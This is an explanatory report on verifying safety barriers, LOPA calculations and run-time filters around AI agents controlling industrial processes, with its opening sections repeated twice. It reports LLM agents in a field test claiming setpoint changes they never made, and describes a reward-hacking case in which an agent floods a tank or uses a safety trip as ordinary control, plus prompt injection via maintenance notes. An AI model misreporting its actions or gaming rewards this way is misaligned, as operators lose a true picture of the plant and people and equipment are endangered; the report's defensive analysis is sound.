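# Verifying the safety protections around AI agents in industrial plants

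## What do AI agents do in industrial plants, and what stands between them and an accident?

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes, such as pumping water or distilling chemicals. Nearly all of it follows rules that engineers wrote in advance. In the past few years, some plant owners have begun to add AI agents, which here means software that uses a learned model to choose and carry out actions on industrial equipment or its control software. A wrong action can injure people or wreck machinery, so engineers put barriers around the process. A barrier is any technical or human measure that prevents a hazardous event or limits its harm. Engineers developed most of these barriers for controllers whose behaviour they could read from a diagram. The evidence on whether the same barriers also contain an AI agent varies a good deal in quality.

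### From the sensor to the control room

Take a storage tank with a base of 2 square metres that overflows when the liquid reaches 4 metres. It holds 8 cubic metres. Liquid enters through an inlet valve and leaves through an outlet pump, and the level h changes at the rate

dh/dt = (inflow − outflow) / 2,

with the flows in cubic metres per minute and h in metres. Each cubic metre of surplus raises the level by half a metre. If the tank stands at 2 metres and the inflow exceeds the outflow by 1 cubic metre a minute, the liquid reaches the rim in four minutes.

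In a conventional plant, a sensor measures the level in a tank and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives valves, motors and pumps. The PLC compares the reading with a target, called a setpoint, and opens or closes the inlet valve a little. The sensor, PLC and valve are part of the basic process control system, which keeps the process at its targets.

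A safety instrumented system (SIS) is a separate set of sensors, logic and valves that brings the process to a safe state when a limit is crossed. On the tank, the SIS is a high-level trip. It has a second level sensor near the top and its own logic, and it closes the inlet valve regardless of the ordinary controls' commands. In the example, an AI agent sets the inflow, and the trip is unchanged.

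Real plants contain hundreds of such loops. Engineers sort the equipment with the Purdue model, whose levels run from the machinery up to the office. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, describe these levels in guidance they wrote with seven partner agencies. Level 0 holds sensors and actuators, and Level 1 holds local controllers such as PLCs. At Level 2, operators monitor and control a single line or process from their screens. Level 3 covers the whole site, including the historian, a database of past readings. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. According to the agencies, predictive machine-learning models typically work at Levels 0 to 3, while large language models, which read and produce text, typically work at Levels 4 and 5. A mistake at those upper levels must pass through more systems before it can affect a valve, but some newer agents have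 fewer systems between them and the equipment.

### Three kinds of agent, and how far each has got

What an agent can change matters most for safety. A learned controller adjusts valves or the targets they follow. A language-model agent supervises the process and, in some designs, issues commands. An engineering agent writes the control code that a programmable logic controller (PLC) later runs.

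Most AI agents in industrial plants in 2026 change nothing by themselves. Krans and Idzikowski (2026), of the engineering firm ACS, write in *Agentic AI in OT* that most industrial deployments are still in the earliest phase, in which an agent monitors equipment, flags anomalies and leaves the decision to a person. TechTarget's *Industrial AI agents are not autonomous equipment* describes the current use as "more coordination than control". In the trade magazine POWER, even a vice president of Siemens Energy, a vendor, calls fully autonomous operation a long-term vision. Krans and Idzikowski add that engineers and operators are trying out AI tools on their own, often without clear rules, so published accounts probably miss some of this use.

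Learned controllers have gone furthest towards closed-loop control, in which the output goes directly to the equipment without a person in between. Developers usually train them by reinforcement learning. The program tries actions, often in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for the results, and shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. The best-documented case is a distillation column at a chemical plant of the Japanese company ENEOS Materials. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to hold a liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as they could. A learned controller took over for 35 days in early 2022. After a longer field test, the supplier, Yokogawa (2023), announced in March 2023 the world's first formal adoption of reinforcement learning for direct control of a plant.

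Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that the controller has run for more than four years without problems traceable to the model, and that in its first year it used about 40% less steam than manual control. Fixed limits constrain its outputs, the plant's alarms and interlocks (automatic blocks on unsafe actions) remain active, and operators can switch it off. This is a respectable length of real closed-loop operation, but the account is the customer's own, in coverage that Yokogawa sponsored. Neither company says how many times a limit or an interlock took effect, which would be the most useful figure for judging the barriers.

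Yokogawa has since commissioned learned controllers at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant, as Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* reports. There is less independent evidence. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) draws on a real deployment, but at a research factory with a single energy system, and its authors expect further difficulties in production plants.

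Other companies keep a person between the model and the plant. Evonik's C4 chemicals business uses AI-based process models at Marl and Antwerp that recommend operating conditions within seconds. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* notes that, in Evonik's published procedure, operators review each recommendation before they adjust anything. Automatic transfer to the control system is still in development. Daily steam use in one process fell by 6% on average after the company introduced the operators' dashboard, though other changes at the plant may have contributed.

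The split between advice and action is even sharper among language-model agents. Honeywell sells an assistant that reads plant data and warns control-room operators of coming trouble. In pilots, it predicted alarms 5 to 10 minutes ahead, according to company figures in Express Computer's *Honeywell launches AI-powered Experion Operations Assistant to enhance industrial control room decision-making*. At a Texas refinery, it forecast five events an average of 12 minutes before the alarm, according to BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI*. We can conclude little about its accuracy from five correct forecasts without knowing how many false ones it made.

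In June 2026 Honeywell introduced a platform whose agents also make decisions on the operator's behalf. *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (Hydrocarbon Processing, 2026) quotes a company executive on bringing autonomous control rooms "into production", but describes the installation at Borouge's Ruwais complex in Abu Dhabi as a proof of concept, with more demonstration to come.

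Researchers have let language models command real equipment. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) tested agents on an air-handling plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. The plant is a test installation made of commercial machines that a PLC runs every day. The agents changed setpoints on the live plant, and every command first passed through a layer of fixed checks. The agents brought the controlled variable into its target band in 12 of 14 runs. The checks blocked 25 of their 61 commands, and in at least four runs the agents reported changes that had not happened.

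The 41% figure for refusals doesn't measure how often the agents would have done damage, because the layer blocks not only values outside the permitted range but also changes that come too soon after the last one or after a person has touched the controls. I think the false reports are more serious than the scoreboard suggests, since an operator who relies on the agent's account of its own actions would have a wrong picture of the plant.

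## What do AI agents do in industrial plants, and what stands between them and an accident?

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes, such as pumping water or distilling chemicals. Nearly all of it follows rules that engineers wrote in advance. In the past few years, some plant owners have begun to add AI agents, which are software that uses a learned model to choose and carry out actions on industrial equipment or its control software. A wrong action can injure people or wreck machinery, so engineers put barriers around a process. A barrier is any technical or human measure that prevents a hazardous event or limits its harm. Engineers developed most of these barriers for controllers whose behaviour they could read from a diagram. The evidence on whether the same barriers also contain AI agents varies a good deal in quality.

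### From the sensor to the control room

Take a storage tank with a base of 2 square metres that overflows when the liquid reaches 4 metres. It holds 8 cubic metres. Liquid enters through an inlet valve and leaves through an outlet pump, and the level h changes at the rate

dh/dt = (inflow − outflow) / 2,

with the flows in cubic metres per minute and h in metres. Each cubic metre of surplus raises the level by half a metre. If the tank stands at 2 metres and the inflow exceeds the outflow by 1 cubic metre a minute, the liquid reaches the rim in four minutes.

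In a conventional plant, a sensor measures the level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives valves, motors and pumps. The PLC compares the reading with a target, called the setpoint, and opens or closes the inlet valve a little. The sensor, PLC and valve are part of the basic process control system, which keeps the process at its setpoints in ordinary operation.

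A safety instrumented system (SIS) is a set of sensors, logic and valves, separate from the ordinary controls, that brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a limit. The tank's SIS is a high-level trip, which uses a second level sensor near the top and its own logic to close the inlet valve regardless of what the ordinary controls are doing. In the example, an AI agent sets the inflow, and the trip is unchanged.

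Real plants contain many such loops. Engineers sort the equipment into levels using the Purdue model, which runs from the machinery up to the office. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, describe these levels in guidance they wrote with seven partner agencies. Level 0 holds sensors and actuators, and Level 1 holds local controllers such as PLCs. At Level 2, operators monitor and control a single line or process from their screens. Level 3 covers the whole site, including the historian, a database of past readings, and Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. According to the agencies, predictive machine-learning models typically work at Levels 0 to 3, while large language models, which read and produce text, typically work at Levels 4 and 5. A mistake at those upper levels has to pass through more systems before it affects a valve, though some newer agents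 work closer to the equipment.

### Three kinds of agent, and how far each has got

What an agent can change matters most for safety. A learned controller adjusts valves or the targets they follow. A language-model agent supervises the process and, in some designs, issues commands. An engineering agent writes the control code that a PLC later runs.

Most AI agents in industrial plants in 2026 change nothing by themselves. *Agentic AI in OT* (Krans and Idzikowski, 2026), from the engineering firm ACS, says that most industrial deployments are still in the earliest phase, in which an agent monitors equipment, flags anomalies and leaves the decision to a person. TechTarget's *Industrial AI agents are not autonomous equipment* calls the current use "more coordination than control". In the trade magazine POWER, even a vice president of Siemens Energy, a vendor, calls fully autonomous operation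 a long-term vision. Krans and Idzikowski add that engineers and operators are trying out AI tools on their own, often without clear rules, so published accounts probably miss some of this use.

Learned controllers have gone furthest towards closed-loop control, where the output goes to the equipment with no person in between. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and shifts towards those that bring higher numerical rewards. The best-documented case is a distillation column at a chemical plant of the Japanese company ENEOS Materials. Operators there used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to hold a liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as they could. A learned controller took over for 35 days in early 2022. After a longer field test, the supplier, Yokogawa (2023), announced in March 2023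 the first formal adoption anywhere of reinforcement learning for direct control of a plant.

Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that the controller has run in closed loop for more than four years without model-related problems and has cut steam use by about 40% compared with manual control. Fixed limits constrain its outputs, the plant's alarms and interlocks (automatic blocks on unsafe actions) remain active, and operators can switch it off. However, this is the customer's own account, in coverage that Yokogawa sponsored. Neither the article nor the 2023 announcement gives the number of times a limit or an interlock had to intervene, which would be the most useful figure for judging these protections.

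Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* reports that Yokogawa has since commissioned learned controllers at the plant. Independent evidence is more limited. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) draws on a real deployment, but at a research factory with a single energy system, and predicts further difficulties in production plants.

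Other companies keep a person between the model and the plant. Evonik's C4 chemicals business uses AI-based process models at Marl and Antwerp that recommend operating conditions within seconds. Under Evonik's published procedure, operators review the recommendations before they adjust anything, according to Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*. Automatic transfer to the control system is still in development. Daily steam use in one process fell by 6% on average after the company introduced a dashboard for operators, but this is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the plant may have contributed.

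The language-model agents on sale mostly give advice. Honeywell offers an assistant that reads plant data and warns control-room operators of coming trouble. In pilots, it predicted alarms 5 to 10 minutes ahead, according to company figures in Express Computer's *Honeywell launches AI-powered Experion Operations Assistant to enhance industrial control room decision-making*. At a Texas refinery, it forecast five events an average of 12 minutes before the alarm, according to BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI*. Without a count of false forecasts, those five correct ones are weak evidence that the assistant is reliable.

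In June 2026 Honeywell introduced a platform whose agents also act on the operator's behalf. *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (Hydrocarbon Processing, 2026) quotes a company executive on bringing autonomous control rooms "into production", but describes the installation at Borouge's Ruwais complex in Abu Dhabi as a proof of concept, with more demonstration to come.

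Researchers have let language models command real equipment. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) had agents change setpoints on a live air-handling plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research, a test installation made of commercial machines and controlled by a PLC. Every command first passed through a layer of fixed checks. The agents brought the controlled variable into its target band in 12 of 14 runs. The checks blocked 25 of the agents' 61 commands, and in at least four runs the agents reported changes they had not made.

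The layer blocks values outside the permitted range, but also changes that come too soon after the last one or after a person has touched the controls, so the 41% refusal rate doesn't measure how often the agents would have done damage. The false reports are more troubling, because an operator who relied on them would be wrong about the state of the plant.

Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, propose a similar approach to recovering from faults, in which the language model suggests an action and a separate validator checks it against rules or a simulation before anything moves. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), agents generated commands for a modular production test environment, and extra training on control tasks made the commands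 more accurate. None of this is routine production use. CISA and its partners advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

Engineering agents affect a plant indirectly, through the code that controls it. Siemens has launched such an agent for automation engineers, according to a news item that accompanies Process Online's *Adversaries leveraging public AI tools to target OT systems*. *How to Secure AI Agent Access to Operational Technology*, from the security vendor Zentera, which like Siemens has a commercial interest in the subject, lists assistants that read and modify PLC logic among the access paths now forming in most industrial enterprises, usually without a formal decision. A faulty line in a PLC program can have no effect for months, until the plant reaches the condition that triggers it.

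The closest independent evidence is about industrial software in general. *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies. The most advanced production use was an assistant at seven companies, an agent with a bounded task such as code review at four, and a group of cooperating agents at one. One company avoided AI-assisted code for embedded devices because review and debugging remained difficult. Tests and automatic code analysis caught particular faults but could not establish that a program did what the engineer meant, so code still had to pass human review. If the same is true of PLC code, human review is also the main safeguard around an engineering agent.

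### Four routes to harm

An agent can simply be wrong. In September 2026 the security company Forescout reported that an AI agent with access to an industrial controller had permanently damaged the device by mistake. On the tank, the false reports that Joo and Kim observed would be enough to cause an accident. The agent would log the inlet valve as closed although the command never went through, and the level would keep climbing. CISA and its partners also warn of model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate over time because the plant produces data unlike its training data, for instance after engineers alter the process.

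Manipulated inputs can cause the same overflow even when the agent works exactly as its makers intended. If an attacker freezes the level reading at 1.5 metres, the agent will keep the inflow steady even when the tank is nearly full. Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, such as a maintenance note. The trip's separate sensor still measures the true level unless the attacker has compromised it too.

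The third route is a badly specified goal. Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, quoted in Yokogawa's announcement, called the design of the reward function the key to reinforcement learning. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* lists the weighting and delay of rewards among the problems encountered in practice. For example, suppose the reward gives 2 more points an hour for running the tank at 3.9 metres than at 3, because a full tank protects the next process from shortages, and deducts 100 points for an overflow. Running near the rim then earns more points overall as long as the tank overflows less than once in 50 hours, so the agent could flood the floor three times a week and still score higher than if it kept the level at 3 metres. If the trip always prevented the overflow in training, and no points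 were deducted when it did, the agent could also learn to use the trip as an ordinary level control.

Finally, the equipment around the agent can fail. When the outlet pump stops, the tank's outflow drops to zero and the agent has minutes to respond. *OperAItor* (2026) presents a simulated chemical plant for studying how language-model agents handle such faults, with 22 alarms and 11 independent safety functions like the tank's trip. Without an agent, 18 of its 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop, and *OperAItor* estimates the loss at $399,000. Owners want agents to prevent such losses, but a stop is often safe, and an agent told to avoid stops may keep a damaged plant running too long. Some failures also disable the barrier itself. If the inlet valve jams open, for example, the trip can no longer stop the flow.

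### What it takes to show that a barrier works

Engineers distinguish between verification, validation and certification. Verification checks that a product meets its written specification. Validation checks that it does its job in its intended use. Certification is a written statement, usually by an outside body, that a product or system meets stated requirements.

A barrier can pass verification but fail validation. Suppose the specification requires the trip to act at 3.9 metres and close the valve within 30 seconds, and a test confirms both. The tank has room for only 0.2 cubic metres above that level. If the outlet pump is stopped and the inflow falls evenly from 1 cubic metre a minute to zero over those 30 seconds, another 0.25 cubic metres enter and the tank overflows, even though the trip met its specification. A certificate for the level sensor would still be valid, because it covers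 only the sensor, not how fast an agent may fill the tank.

Reliability has its own vocabulary. A demand is an occasion on which a barrier has to act, and the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that it fails to do so. A trip with a PFD of 0.005 fails, on average, once in 200 demands. IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, groups these values into four safety integrity levels (SIL):

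| Level | PFD | One failure, on average, in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 demands |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 demands |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 demands |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 demands |

Under IEC 61508, these PFD bands apply only to functions that act no more than once a year. A conventional controller on a well-designed tank might stay within that limit for decades. If an agent drives the level up to the trip every week, the standard instead rates the trip by its dangerous failures per hour.

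## How much risk reduction can be claimed when an AI agent runs the process?

Plant engineers usually answer this kind of question with layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a short calculation that estimates how often a particular accident will happen and compares that with the frequency the owner will tolerate. Chemical companies developed LOPA in the 1990s, and engineers have probably done several million of these analyses since. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), two of whom were among the method's originators, explain in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* that the result is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, and is valid only if analysts follow the method's rules. Several of those rules limit how far an owner may rely on the ordinary controls, and an agent that runs the process works within those controls.

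### From cause to frequency

An analyst starts with one cause and one consequence, such as a fault in the tank's level control that leads to an overflow. The next step is to estimate how often the cause occurs, which analysts call the frequency of the initiating event. For equipment, this is a failure rate per year. For a human task, it is the number of times a year that people do the task, multiplied by the chance of an error each time. The analyst then multiplies this frequency by the PFD of each barrier:

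accident frequency = initiating frequency × PFD of barrier 1 × PFD of barrier 2 × …

Suppose the tank's level control fails dangerously 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. An alarm then calls an operator, who fails to stop the flow one time in ten (a PFD of 0.1, which needs its own evidence). If the operator fails, the trip should act, but it fails one time in 100 (a PFD of 0.01). The tank therefore overflows 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years on average.

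Whether that is good enough depends on what a spill would do. After a petrol tank overflowed and caused the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield depot in England, British regulators and companies produced *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), which includes a guide to LOPA for tank overflows. Under its environmental criteria, an accident that forces local people to evacuate is "major". Such an accident is unacceptable at a frequency above 1 in 10,000 (0.0001) a year and acceptable below 1 in a million. In between, the owner must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. If a spill from the tank would force an evacuation, 0.0001 a year is the highest frequency its owner could defend.

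That figure covers only one cause. The analyst has to repeat the calculation for every other cause and compare the sum with the criterion, because a single neglected cause can outweigh the rest. For example, the tank's trip closes the same inlet valve that the ordinary controls use. If that valve jams open once in 1,000 years and nothing else can stop the flow, it adds 0.001 overflows a year, ten times the original figure. A separate shut-off valve for the trip would cut the addition to 0.00001 a year. From here on, the example includes one.

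### What a barrier must do to count

Published lists of the tests for a barrier vary in length. Primatech, a process safety consultancy, gives seven attributes proposed by the American Center for Chemical Process Safety. These can be reduced to four: specific, independent, dependable and auditable.

A barrier is specific if it can prevent the accident in question on its own. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* requires it to detect the danger, decide what to do and act in time. An additional level sensor with an alarm is only part of a barrier unless a person or device can also stop the flow. A trip that closes its valve too slowly also gets no credit for risk reduction.

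An independent barrier still works after the initiating event has happened and other barriers have failed. If a tank's level gauge sticks, an alarm that uses the same gauge won't sound, so the analyst can't count it as an independent barrier.

Dependability is a property of the barrier as installed, including the people who maintain it. Bridges and colleagues cite several companies that compared their records on pressure relief valves. The relief valves had PFDs of 0.001 to 0.02, but the chance that someone had disabled one by leaving a neighbouring isolation valve closed was about 0.01 to 0.04, even where the isolation valve was tagged to stay open. Similarly, an analyst who leaves out human errors, such as forgetting to remove a bypass, can rate a trip at SIL 3 when its real performance is SIL 1.

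Finally, the owner must be able to audit the barrier, which means testing it and keeping records that support the claimed PFD. Bridges and colleagues report that most companies they deal with have no programme for testing how people respond to critical alarms. An AI agent would probably be harder to audit than a person, because test results from before a retraining may not apply to the retrained model.

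### Limits on the ordinary controls

IEC 61511, which applies the principles of IEC 61508 to process plants, limits how low a failure rate can be claimed for the basic process control system and how much risk reduction can be credited to any protection it provides.

An owner must assume that the control system starts accidents at a rate of at least one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so the minimum is 0.088 failures a year, which most companies round to 0.1. The tank's initiating frequency is already at this minimum, so its owner may not use a lower one.

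Ed Marszal, a long-standing member of the American committee that works on the standard, calls this figure "really pessimistic" in a podcast from his consultancy, Kenexis. He calculates that it would mean ten such failures a year at a small plant with 100 control loops, which seems too many. He still accepts the limit because plants often change control loops without formal review, and an operator who leaves a loop in manual can cause a dangerous failure. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* also cites looser control over changes, and adds that a good operating record does not entitle an owner to a better figure.

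An analyst can credit each barrier that runs in the control system with a risk reduction of at most 10, or a PFD no lower than 0.1. The standard also lets the analyst count only one such barrier if a control-system failure started the trouble, and at most two if it started elsewhere, for instance with a failed pump. In another episode of the Kenexis podcast, Marszal explains that two barriers that share only a processor can together reduce the risk by a factor of 100, but his analysis of the shared parts rules out a factor of 1,000.

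These limits are in the 2016 edition, which remains current. IEC (2026) describes IEC 61511:2026 as a discounted pack of existing parts from 2016 to 2020, so it is not a revision. The part that contains the requirements is still the 2016 text with a 2017 amendment.

### Why an agent falls under these limits

According to *BPCS Requirements*, a compilation of IEC 61511's clauses, the standard defines the control system as the system that responds to signals from the process, other programmable systems or operators and generates the outputs that make the plant run as desired, without performing a safety function. This definition applies whether engineers wrote the control rules or a model learned them. A learned controller that opens the tank's inlet valve fits it, as does a language-model agent that changes the level setpoint.

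Agents that only give advice don't count as barriers either. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* covers an older equivalent, software that helps operators keep track of tank filling. The operator who uses the software also has to stop the flow, so an analyst may treat it as making the operator more reliable, but not as a separate barrier. The guidance also warns that operators can come to rely on such software to tell them when to act. An assistant that forecasts alarms, like the one Honeywell sells, would presumably be treated the same way.

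The case for the limits is stronger for agents than for conventional controllers, because retraining, a reworded prompt or an update from the model's supplier can change an agent's behaviour without any visible change to the plant. Operating records are also still short. The learned controller at ENEOS Materials has run for more than four years. If it ran continuously, that is about 35,000 hours, roughly a third of the 100,000 hours in the limit.

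An agent may also fail far more often than once in 100,000 hours, and the standard's minimum is not evidence that it won't. Methods for estimating the real rate are immature. The Idaho National Laboratory (INL) in the United States lists a reliability analysis for control systems with machine learning as one of its development tasks.

An owner who wants to claim a lower failure rate has to design, test and maintain the agent as a safety system under IEC 61511, with the same strict control over changes. Otherwise, if the agent upsets the tank more often than the old controls did, the analyst must count the extra upsets. The initiating frequency stays at 0.1 even if the plant benefits from fewer upsets.

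### The tank with an agent in control

Suppose the agent now sets the inflow and keeps the tank fuller, so the level gets out of control 0.5 times a year instead of 0.1. Suppose also that the operator sees alarms only on a display where the agent ranks and summarises them. The error that raises the level could then also hide the alarm, so the analyst gives the alarm no credit (a PFD of 1). The tank now overflows 0.5 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.005 times a year, or once in 200 years, which is fifty times as often as before.

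| Arrangement | Initiating events a year | Alarm PFD | Trip PFD | Overflows a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional control | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Agent, alarm on the agent's display | 0.5 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Agent, alarm with its own sensor and display | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |

The trip is unchanged, but with the agent it has to act once every two years. Under conventional control, it had to act only once in 100 years because the operator dealt with nine out of ten upsets.

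To get back to 0.0001 overflows a year by improving the trip alone, the owner would need a trip PFD of 0.0002, which is in the SIL 3 band. With a separate alarm in place, a trip PFD of 0.002, in the less demanding SIL 2 band, would be enough.

The owner might also want credit for a run-time safety filter, which checks each of the agent's commands before it reaches the equipment. But if the filter and the alarm both run in the ordinary control system, the owner can claim credit for only one of them, because the agent's error is a control-system failure. With both installed, the best result the owner can claim is therefore 0.0005, rather than the 0.00005 that credit for both would give.

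The 0.5 is the weakest number in the calculation because it is an assumption. An owner would have to estimate it from experience with similar agents. Demand rates can also change unnoticed. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* warns that an analysis may rely on a tank's usual level, which can change in normal operation without anyone realising that the analysis no longer holds. For example, a tank that always ran nearly empty may have had no realistic way to overflow until an agent began to fill it. A note in IEC 61511 suggests reviewing changes to the control system for their effect on demands. An owner therefore has good reason to repeat the LOPA before an agent takes over and after each change that could affect how it runs the tank.

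### More than one demand a year

Multiplying the demand rate by the PFD is inaccurate when a trip has to act often. Suppose the tank's trip develops a hidden fault once in 50 years on average, and technicians test it every year. A fault stays hidden for about six months, so the trip is out of action 1% of the time and its PFD is 0.01. If the agent drives the level up to the trip point every week, the formula predicts 52 × 0.01 = 0.52 overflows a year.

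That can't be right for a trip that breaks only once in 50 years. After the trip breaks, the next demand comes within a week, causes an overflow and reveals the fault. The tank therefore overflows about 0.02 times a year.

This is why IEC 61508 measures a safety function by its dangerous failures per hour when demands come more than once a year. The trip's 0.02 failures a year are about 2.3 per million hours, which is within the SIL 1 band of 1 to 10 per million hours. More frequent demands would make little difference to the number of overflows, because almost every failure of the trip already leads to one. The tank still overflows 200 times as often as it did under conventional control.

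### Shared sensors, networks and write access

Multiplying PFDs also assumes that the barriers fail independently of each other and of the initiating event. A common cause is a single fault that breaks this assumption. Suppose the agent and the trip read the same level sensor, and a falsely low reading causes one in 20 of the agent's 0.5 upsets a year. The trip can't respond to those upsets, so they lead to 0.025 overflows a year. The other upsets add 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.01, or about 0.005. The total is about 0.03 overflows a year, six times the result with separate sensors. Better logic or a better valve can't bring the total below 0.025.

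*BPCS Requirements* prohibits a SIS from sharing a device with the control system if one failure of that device could both create the demand and disable the safety function, unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. Separate sensors don't entirely remove the problem because, as Marszal points out in the Kenexis podcast, two sensors with separate connections to the same fluid can still plug at the same time.

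A shared network can have a similar effect. If the agent, the alarm and the filter all depend on one network, an overload could leave the agent with old readings and the operator with no alarm. IEC 61511 allows the SIS to exchange data with the control system only if the link cannot impair a safety function. The tank's trip should therefore work just as well with the network cable unplugged.

Write access is the more serious concern with agents, because it lets an agent change a barrier. An agent that can raise the trip's limit or bypass the trip for maintenance could disable it through the same mistake that overfills the tank. *BPCS Requirements* recommends restricting what other systems can write to the SIS. Read-only access would let the agent see the trip's status without this risk. Engineering agents can create a less visible link between the level control and the trip. If one agent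 programs both, it could build the same misunderstanding of how the tank works into each.

Adding a second AI agent to check the first may not help much. Under IEC 61511, a backup controller does not count as independent of the main one, because the two share firmware and can have the same undetected faults. Bridges and colleagues similarly say that an analyst may not count the same shift of operators twice in one scenario. By the same reasoning, two copies of one language model should not count as two barriers, even if they have different instructions.

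Bridges and colleagues rule out LOPA where barriers are not independent. The analyst then needs a more detailed method, such as a fault tree, which traces how combinations of failures, including shared ones, lead to the accident. Analysts often miss the overlap between barriers. After Buncefield, HSE, the British safety regulator, examined early studies of fuel-tank overfilling in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*. The tanks had no AI agent, but the problems HSE found still included crediting the same operators twice and making no allowance for common causes.

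## How do run-time safety filters check an agent's commands?

A run-time safety filter can pass, change or block an agent's command, and a good one reduces how often the agent drives the tank to its trip point. The simplest filters check only the command itself. More complex ones predict the command's effect, so they depend on a model, sensor readings and timing, any of which can be wrong.

### Limits on single commands

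The simplest filter compares each command with a fixed range and a maximum rate of change, using only the new command and the previous one. It either rejects a value outside the limits or replaces it with the nearest permitted value. Google used such checks on the learned controller for data-centre cooling that it described in 2018. The controller sent new settings every five minutes, and the local control system compared them with the operators' limits before carrying them out.

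Engineers can read such limits and test every boundary, but the limits do not depend on the state of the plant. Suppose the tank's permitted inflow is 0 to 1.5 cubic metres a minute. If the level is 2 metres and the outflow is 1 cubic metre a minute, an inflow of 1.1 is well within the range, yet the tank overflows in 40 minutes if nothing changes.

*OperAItor* describes a worse case in a simulated chemical plant. A drum that collects liquid from a distillation column was leaking, and the agent lowered the drum's level setpoint to another permitted value. The controls then drew more liquid out of the leaking drum. The plant tripped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes without an agent.

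### Rules about sequences of commands

Two commands that are each safe alone can cause an accident together. Opening the tank's inlet to 1 cubic metre a minute is safe while the outlet pump removes the same amount, and stopping the pump is safe while the inlet is closed. An agent that does both fills the upper half of the tank in four minutes, and a filter that checks one command at a time will allow both.

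A sequence filter also reads a log of earlier commands and events, and blocks any command that would break a rule given that history. For the tank, one rule could allow the pump to stop only if the inlet has closed and has not reopened since. A matching rule would prevent the agent from opening the inlet while the pump is off.

Rules can also depend on when operations happen. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) wrote some rules in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and elapsed time, and ran them through an existing monitoring program. One rule flags the third operation of a device within six hours, but allows the same operations if they are more than six hours apart. The team wrote the test logs itself, so the test shows that the language can express such rules, but not how many faults they would catch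 in a plant.

Sequence rules cover only the combinations that somebody thought of, and they need an accurate log. The agents in Joo and Kim's tests reported changes they had not made, so the log should record what the valve and pump did rather than what the agent reported.

### Switching to a trusted controller

The Simplex arrangement pairs a complex controller, here the agent, with a simple one that engineers trust. A monitor reads the state of the plant and hands control to the simple controller before the process gets too close to a limit. Unlike a trip, which stops the flow, the simple controller can keep the process running, for example by holding the tank at 2 metres until an operator switches the agent back on.

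The difficulty is knowing when to switch. The review *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) explains that a process can be within its limits now but already unable to avoid breaking them later. As in the earlier example of the trip, with the tank's pump stopped and an inflow of 1 cubic metre a minute, the level rises another 0.125 metres during the 30 seconds that the inlet valve takes to close. If the valve starts closing when the level is already above 3.875 metres, the level will therefore exceed its limit.

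The monitor needs an additional margin for the time between its checks. If it checks once a minute, the level can rise by half a metre between checks, so the monitor has to switch at 3.375 metres. If it checks every six seconds, it doesn't have to switch until 3.825 metres.

In control theory, an invariant set is a set of states that the process never has to leave. The Simplex arrangement needs one for its trusted controller. For the tank, a single level defines the set for a given inflow and outflow. For a distillation column, where dozens of temperatures and levels affect each other, the set is much harder to calculate, and an error in the model puts the switching point in the wrong place.

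### Shields around learned controllers

A shield corrects individual actions while the learned controller continues to run the process. It takes the state of the process and the proposed action, and uses a model to check whether the process could still stay safe after that action. If not, the shield substitutes another action.

Shields are especially useful during training, when the controller tries bad actions as well as good ones. The *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) distinguishes limits that hold on average from limits that hold at every step. Process plants typically need limits that hold at every step, during training as well as in use. Standard methods for training a controller under constraints mostly provide limits that hold only on average, and only once training is complete.

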